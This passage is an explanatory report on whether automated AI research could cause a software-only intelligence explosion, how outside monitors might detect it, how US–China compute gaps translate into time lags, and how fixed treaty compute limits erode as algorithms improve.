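A laboratory with plenty of chips still needs people to think up experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and it can't double its research staff in a week. If AI systems could do this work, a developer could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed. Each improvement they found would let the same chips run more of them, or more capable ones, to look for the next improvement. If this loop keeps speeding up while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is called software-only acceleration. It is the worst case for a monitor who counts chips, because the count would barely change.

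### The loop and the number that decides it

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the loop roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that can do every part of AI research.
2. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so the developer then uses the training chips to run copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that enough chips to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.
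3. The copies find improvements that halve the compute each of them needs, so the same chips can run twice as many.
4. This larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which takes more work because the easy ones are gone.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress stays at a constant pace only if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

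Economists summarize this with a returns parameter, r:

A ∝ H^r

A is algorithmic efficiency and H is all the research effort so far. Doubling H multiplies A by 2^r. Turned around, doubling A requires multiplying H by 2^(1/r). The workforce is also twice as large as it was during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. That comes to 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7, and 0.85 times as long if r is 1.3. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones go like this:

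| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| Total for five doublings (32×) | about 300 days | 150 days | about 110 days |
| Total for ten doublings (1,024×) | about 4.4 years | 300 days | about 160 days |

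At r = 1.3, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 200 days. The doublings would have to stop, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do, and r must fall toward zero as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching it.

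Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would rise 32-fold in about ten months before progress slowed much. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to what leading AI systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and more spending combined.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

Nobody has run the full loop, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in efficiency at 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and growth in research staff at 0.86 (a factor of 2.4), so r is 1.07. The paper compares this with earlier estimates, including two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers.

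| Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models against laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Several fields, Forethought's judgment | none given | 1 to 4 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1 partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. If research staff grows 2.4× a year, efficiency must grow faster than that for r to be above 1. Anson Ho's interval for algorithmic progress, 2× to 50× a year, would put r between 0.8 and 4.5. That interval is for training efficiency, though, and the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how efficiently they run. For running efficiency, the one study that removed the effect of hardware has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× a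 year, which would put r between 0.5 and 2.2.

Research effort is also hard to count. A count of papers about language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a component of the Transformer that drew heavily on computer vision, and a count of one company's staff misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, in which case including it would raise r.

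A high r also matters little if the extra AI researchers can't do the work. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability* therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Using METR's time horizon, the paper estimates a value of 3.45 for the second condition, well above the threshold of 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of its simulations.

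The paper warns against reading that share as a probability, and its model ignores the compute that experiments need. The Davidson and Houlden forecast also depends heavily on its inputs, which include an assumed 60% chance that progress accelerates. It gives a 60% chance that the loop would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten.

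### What could slow the loop down

Training each new generation of models can keep large data centers busy for months. The loop can't produce a doubling every few days if each doubling has to wait for a long training run. Forethought replies that the developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, the developer could finish in 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. AI researchers could also work on prompts, tools and post-training, which don't require a new pre-training run. These are good reasons to think training time would delay acceleration rather than prevent it. But the simple formula ignores the fact that chips training a new model can't run AI researchers at the same time.

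Experiments are a more serious obstacle, because on a fixed stock of chips the number of AI researchers can grow but the compute for their experiments can't. Whitfill and Wu studied data from four laboratories but could not settle whether extra researchers can make up for that. Ho and Whitfill calculated what happens to r if extra researchers can partly make up for it. If 1% more experiment compute adds 0.67% to research effort, then 1% more researchers add only 0.33%, and r falls to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to about 0.6, and all their other central estimates end up below 1.

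But better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Forethought has argued. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the two inputs would grow together and r would return to its original value. AI researchers might also waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Even so, Forethought lowered its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

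Reducing the compute needed for small experiments doesn't help with ideas that work only near the scale of the largest training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, physical compute also stops growing to the new scales where such ideas start to work. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that this could make the feedback loop weaker than past data suggest, because much past progress needed growing compute. It also argues that the loop could be stronger than those data suggest if it started after years of building ever larger clusters, because AI systems could then find methods that nobody had been able to test before.

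Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to an assumption behind all these values of r. Standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double the number of robots it makes, but two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve little more than one. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

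Some of the work can't be divided among researchers. If a project needs ten week-long training runs, each designed around the results of the one before, it takes ten weeks no matter how many are available. Researchers also have to share results, avoid repeating each other's work and agree on which directions to pursue. Trammell calls the tools that help with this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

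If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than AI technology itself, progress explodes but takes longer to do so. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

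AI systems doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. Each copy could also get smarter, which would speed up research without adding researchers. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

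Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone does this, the argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates for an explosion, but not to rule one out.

### How much AI speeds up research now

AI already does much of the work at leading laboratories, although people still direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as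 they would without AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much researchers' output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job and code that hardly anyone needs. The laboratory's overall progress speeds up less, because research also depends on chips. With a weight of 0.55 on labor, 2.8 times as much output per researcher makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

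AI helps most when a person has already set the goal. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, but these were all moments picked because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

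In *Contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase show signs of AI uplift* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a speedup at OpenAI from outside the company, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

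| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days with over 24 hours' worth of unassisted work |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

The rise since late 2025 is much larger than the statistical error. The hours are rough estimates, and for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. They also give only an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Because Codex is a product, the data don't measure how fast OpenAI's research on training methods is going.

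A controlled trial would give better evidence, but trials have become hard to run. In a February update on its study of software developers, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of participants were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR was also losing the developers who expected the most from AI, so the study was likely to miss the largest gains.

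METR made a newer estimate inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, unreleased models' test scores and staff interviews. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. That puts AI's contribution at about 1.8×, close to Kwa's result. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

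These measurements aren't enough to determine r. Compute at the leading laboratories has been growing quickly, and people still do some of the work, so a doubling of the pace is compatible with every estimate of r in the table above. Direct evidence would have to come from a laboratory where AI did nearly all the research and progress kept accelerating after its supply of chips stopped growing.

### What would show from outside

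AI systems that do research need chips to run on, but a monitor couldn't work out the size of this workforce from the number of chips. Forethought notes that the first models able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later improvements would let the same chips do the work of many more.

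The developer wouldn't need to build anything either, because it could move chips from serving customers to research, as with reinforcement learning. The buildings would look much the same from above. A company that split its chips evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could increase its research compute by 50% by moving half of the customers' share to research.

Most of the signs would be commercial. Customers might face tighter usage limits, higher prices or slower answers, and revenue might stop growing while the company kept buying chips. An ordinary chip shortage could also cause any of these. A state laboratory with no customers would show none of these signs.

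A chip count still helps in estimating how fast the loop could run. In the simple model, a project with a tenth of the chips starts with a tenth of the AI researchers, and each doubling takes ten times as long. With r at 1.3, its first 32-fold gain would take about three years instead of under four months. The real difference would probably be smaller, since a larger workforce duplicates more of its own work. But an estimate of what those chips can do would soon be out of date, because effective compute would grow 32-fold while physical compute stayed the same.

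The best evidence is in Anthropic's own records. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, Anthropic shared a nonpublic document with results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such measures are among the most relevant for judging how close companies are to fully automating AI research.

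Outsiders can also watch for a sudden improvement in released models, but this can mislead them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, six months after the speedup in Epoch AI's own capability index. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, well before AI wrote most of their code. A monitor who took faster progress as proof of automated research would have raised a false alarm in 2024. A monitor could also miss automated research if a developer kept its best models for internal use, because its public models would show no acceleration.

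## Turning a gap in computing power into a gap in time

A government with seven times as much computing power as a rival will want to know how long its lead will last. The catch-up rates described earlier provide a rough way to convert a compute ratio into a time gap in months. The conversion below is an illustration, not an established forecasting method.

### The conversion

Suppose the leader has just trained its best model with C FLOP, and the follower can gather only C/G, so that G is the compute gap. The follower can't match the model today. But if the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of a each year, the requirement after t years is C/aᵗ. The follower can match the model at the time T when the requirement has fallen to the compute it has:

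C / a^T = C / G

C cancels out, which leaves a^T = G, or

T = ln G / ln a

At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the follower waits one year if the gap is 10× and two years if it is 100×.

The follower's stock of chips usually grows as well. If its compute multiplies by h each year, it has (C/G) × h^T after T years, and the wait gets shorter:

T = ln G / (ln a + ln h)

T is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, and the leader will have advanced by then. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, G stays constant and the follower stays T behind.

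### What the American and Chinese totals count

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with the total compute available to Chinese firms. The American total includes chips in the country regardless of who uses them, and the Chinese total includes American compute that Chinese firms rent remotely. A ratio of 7 therefore doesn't mean that American AI companies have seven times as much compute as Chinese ones.

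The future gap depends heavily on American policy, so Rhodium Group worked out two scenarios. In the first, the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American AI compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5, or to 3 if China also scales up its own chip production.

In the second scenario, the US government enforces strict controls on rented compute and chip smuggling, and withdraws the licenses that let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. That raises the 2027 gap from 6 to 12. By 2030 the gap reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and falls to 5 if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two scenarios.

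The table converts these gaps into months, with the follower's own compute held fixed.

| Compute gap | Scenario | Months at 3× a year | Months at 10× a year | Months at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Transactional with weak production, or strict with strong production, 2030 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | Transactional, 2027 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
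| 12 | Strict, 2027 | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| 17 | Strict, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 31 | 15 | 8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the gap adds the same number of months at a given catch-up rate, however large the gap already is. Strict controls that raise the gap from 6 to 12 give the leader about eight more months at a catch-up rate of 3×, fewer than four at 10×, and two at 60×. Across the table, the catch-up rate affects the wait more than the size of the gap does. Moving from the fastest rate to the slowest multiplies the wait by 3.7, compared with 2.6 for moving from the smallest gap to the largest.

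Growth in the follower's compute shortens all these times. If Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world's 8-bit AI compute has been growing, the three figures for a sevenfold gap would fall to about 12, 7 and 5 months.

China would need foreign chips to grow that fast. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. That makes the scenarios with strong Chinese production look optimistic. The United States is also trying to cut off other sources. A new Commerce Department rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centers.

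### How far behind Chinese models are

The simplest check on these figures is the lag that testers have measured. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025. With a sevenfold gap in computing power, a seven-month lag would fit a catch-up rate between 10× and 60× a year.

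Reported lags for 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results into one score for each model, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, it looked as good as American models that were two months old.

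CAISI had chosen its tests in advance. Some were private, so developers could not have trained on their questions. In one private test, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but an independent comparison shows the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

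In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and estimates of the lag dropped. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October and scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

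Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so the lag was 52 days if counted to the start of sales.

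These figures show the lag at its smallest, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. By December 3 the lag had reached 93 days. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and those would matter to a monitor too.

A single figure for a model's lag can also hide a weakness in the skill the monitor is worried about. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest leading models on preliminary tests of hacking skills, in the same month that analysts were talking about a gap of weeks.

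The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes the same point about different fields, and also distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. The measured lags are the time since the leader had what the follower has now, while the formula estimates how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal only if the compute gap and the pace of progress hold steady. If strict controls double the gap in 2027, the lags measured in 2026 will underestimate later ones.

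### Running the formula backwards

If the compute gap and the lag are both known, the formula gives the catch-up rate:

a × h = G^(1/T)

A gap of 8, which is within Rhodium Group's range of 6 to 12 for 2027, and the average lag of seven months give a rate of 8^(12/7), or about 35× a year. This rate is very sensitive to the lag.

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Implied a × h, with a gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
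| 14 months | Longest Chinese lag since 2023 | 6× |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests | 23× |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag since 2023 | 35× |
| 4 months | Shortest Chinese lag since 2023 | 512× |
| 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | about 140,000× |

The last figure is implausible as a rate of progress. A large training run takes about three months, so Moonshot had probably started work before the model it matched came out. The formula applies to a follower who waits until a method needs less computing power, not to a competitor developing a similar model at the same time.

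Even the more believable 35× combines growth in compute with better methods. If Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, better methods would have to account for only 14×. Both 35× and 14× fall within Anson Ho's interval of 2× to 50× for algorithmic progress, so the simplest explanation is that good methods spread quickly.

Uncounted chips would have the same effect on the result. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding more than 60% to China's total. If an analyst missed an addition of that size, a gap of 8 would really be 5, and the implied rate would drop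 from 35× to 16×. Rhodium Group's total is supposed to include compute from such sources, but the wide interval on the smuggling estimate suggests that any total could be far off.

The third possibility is distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models since 2024 through bulk subscriptions. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). An analyst quoted in the same article credited Chinese laboratories with a form of attention that makes the attention calculations an order of magnitude simpler. Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others. It is only part of the work a model does, so the saving in computation on a whole training run would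 be smaller.

*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary by She Zongming (2026) for a Chinese news site, argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had tightened their defenses. Moonshot credits its own designs, including a new optimizer and a new kind of attention. This is decent evidence that distillation doesn't explain everything, but only weak evidence that it explains nothing, since Moonshot could have collected American models' outputs earlier.

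Suppose distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far. The effective gap shrinks from 8 to about 2.7, and the implied rate falls from 35× to about 5×. (The measured catch-up rates already include some of this effect, so a monitor who combines a high rate with a separate allowance for distillation will count it twice.)

One computing gap and one time lag aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the result shows only their combined effect. The best policy depends on which explanation matters most. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models. If uncounted chips are the main cause, customs officers and cloud companies could do more. Neither approach would help much against ideas that spread through papers and job changes.

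### Whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same explanations from the follower's side. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A follower in that position could invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the leader's outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

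Developers with less compute probably won't close the gap by inventing better methods. Scarcity does push them to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones. But the leading developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

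Developers can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. By Raschka's measure, R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model at its level, which puts that model in September 2024, when o1 appeared. A tenfold saving in 130 days is equivalent to more than 600× a year. Projecting that rate forward would be a mistake, because it followed a one-time event, o1's demonstration that a new kind of training worked.

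A follower who knew the leader's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so very small values of T in the table are unrealistic. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

Distillation looks like the most promising method for the follower. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the gain on a mathematics test was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude. On a set of science questions, it was equivalent to only a severalfold increase. Olmo 3, a model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

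But smaller students learn less. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and they probably still need reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many tasks.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. It also suggests that Chinese models had stayed about the same distance behind because the overall compute gap had not changed much. This fits the formula, which gives a constant lag when G is constant. The evidence for Epoch AI's explanation is thin, since nobody has good figures for the total compute budgets of most Chinese laboratories, and the gap in training compute had grown somewhat.

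That article came out in April 2026, before Kimi K3. The newer Kimi models shortened the lag on public indexes, even though Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) still judged in August that the G7 and its partners dominated chips and cloud computing. Their paper, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the two sides' AI models as at parity, which a monitor who looked only at hardware would not have expected.

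### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the leader and the follower would get equally good models from equal compute today, which is often false. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 138.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3, according to Epoch AI, and was trained with about an 88th of the compute. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, DeepSeek should have needed 23 months to match Grok 3, but it released R1 four weeks before Grok 3 came out.

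An analyst who knew how the two sides' methods compared could correct for this by calculating the effective gap, which is G multiplied by the leader's private efficiency and divided by the follower's. With a physical gap of 7, a rate of 10×, and equally efficient methods, the follower needs about 10 months to catch up. If the leader's secret methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, the time rises to about 16 months. If the follower's are three times as efficient as the leader's, it falls to about four.

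Methods that work best at large scale make the wait longer. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 5 at the leader's scale, but only by a factor of 2 at a seventh of that scale. Once both developers have adopted it, the effective gap is 7 × 5/2, or 17.5, and at a catch-up rate of 10× a year the wait goes from 10 months to 15. A monitor won't see this in published catch-up rates, because they mostly describe how fast small models matched old capabilities.

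A national total also includes much compute that isn't used to develop frontier models. The leading laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI has pointed out, and they use part of their own to serve customers. The gap between two laboratories can therefore differ greatly from the gap between their countries. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. At 10× a year, that would mean a time gap of one to two years, much longer than most of the lags testers have measured.

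A government can also change the gap between projects by reallocating compute, without buying more chips. Say the United States has 7 units of compute and China has 1. If the leading American laboratory and a Chinese laboratory each use a tenth of their country's total, they have 0.7 and 0.1 units, so the gap between them is sevenfold, the same as between the countries. But if the Chinese government gave half of the country's compute to one project, that project would have 0.5 units and the gap would shrink to 1.4-fold. At 10× a year, the wait would fall from 10 months to less than two. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers a Chinese strategy of pooling chips for a single frontier model. The real gain would be smaller, because moving that much compute would disrupt many other users and chips scattered over many sites are hard to use for one pre-training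 run.

Finally, the formula gives the time to match a capability that already exists. Passing the leader is a different problem, because public progress helps both sides and cancels out. The time to draw level becomes

T = ln G / ln(g_F / g_L)

where g_F and g_L are the yearly growth factors of the follower's and the leader's effective compute, and G is the effective gap at the start. If the two grow equally fast, the follower never draws level, however high the catch-up rate is. In Rhodium Group's most favorable scenario for China, the gap falls from 7 in 2027 to 3 in 2030, so Chinese compute grows about 1.33 times as fast as American compute each year. With equally good methods on both sides, parity would take about seven years from 2027, compared with the six to 21 months it would take to match the American models of 2027.

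A follower could catch up sooner with a private breakthrough. The leader could also pull further ahead because, as Epoch AI notes, companies with more compute can run more AI systems on their own research. If the leader's methods improved faster as a result, the time gap would grow even if the ratio of chips stayed at seven to one.

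## How far a hidden project could get below a compute limit

A treaty could hold back both the leader and the followers by banning training runs above a certain size. A state that wanted to cheat could stay under the limit and rely on better methods, or run a hidden project on chips that inspectors had not found, and both become easier every year as algorithms improve.

### How a fixed limit wears away

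The time-gap formula also shows how long a fixed limit lasts, with the limit, M, in place of the follower's compute. At a catch-up rate of a, a capability that takes L FLOP to train today will take L / aᵗ after t years. The limit stops ruling it out when that number has fallen to M:

t = ln(L / M) / ln a

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit is strict by today's standards, and DeepSeek-V3, which took about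 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded it. The team chose a low limit partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today has to need only a hundredth as much compute before anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. The table shows how long that takes, both for this capability and for those that need larger runs today.

| Training compute needed today | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough, at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
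|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (among the largest runs of 2025) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Scher and colleagues use the 3× figure in their argument, but Aaron Scher's own guess for catch-up progress is 20× a year. At that rate, the hundredfold margin lasts about 18 months.

All these rates come from years when research was open and the largest runs kept growing, and a treaty would change both. Once a hidden project had matched the models that existed when the treaty began, it would have no more advanced models to copy, so its progress toward superintelligence would probably be slower. Holding compute fixed might also slow algorithmic progress. At Forethought's figure of one doubling in efficiency every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, the margin would last about seven years, although that figure leaves out gains from better data and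 post-training.

The draft agreement sets a separate limit on post-training because many capable models already exist. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those weights, so the agreement bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, which is one-fortieth of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute. But a small amount of extra training improved the first reasoning models about as much as ten times more pre-training would have, so 10²³ FLOP of post-training with a good new method could improve a model much more than the amount of compute suggests.

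### Lowering the limits

The obvious remedy is to lower the limits as methods improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the threshold for the ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ FLOP after two years. At 10× a year, it would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, which is the current threshold for monitoring.

The draft allows this but sets no schedule. The head of the coalition's technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. A government whose companies were training useful models just under the old limit would have a reason to veto the change.

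The council would have some evidence, because the technical body can test models from approved runs to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. But approved runs may use only methods on an official list, so these tests could miss a better method that a hidden project had found.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Their agreement requires states to register any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 3× a year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after two and a half years. At 10× it would take 14 months, and at 60× about eight months. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. The team doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would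 be wrong to try.

### Finding the clusters that nobody declared

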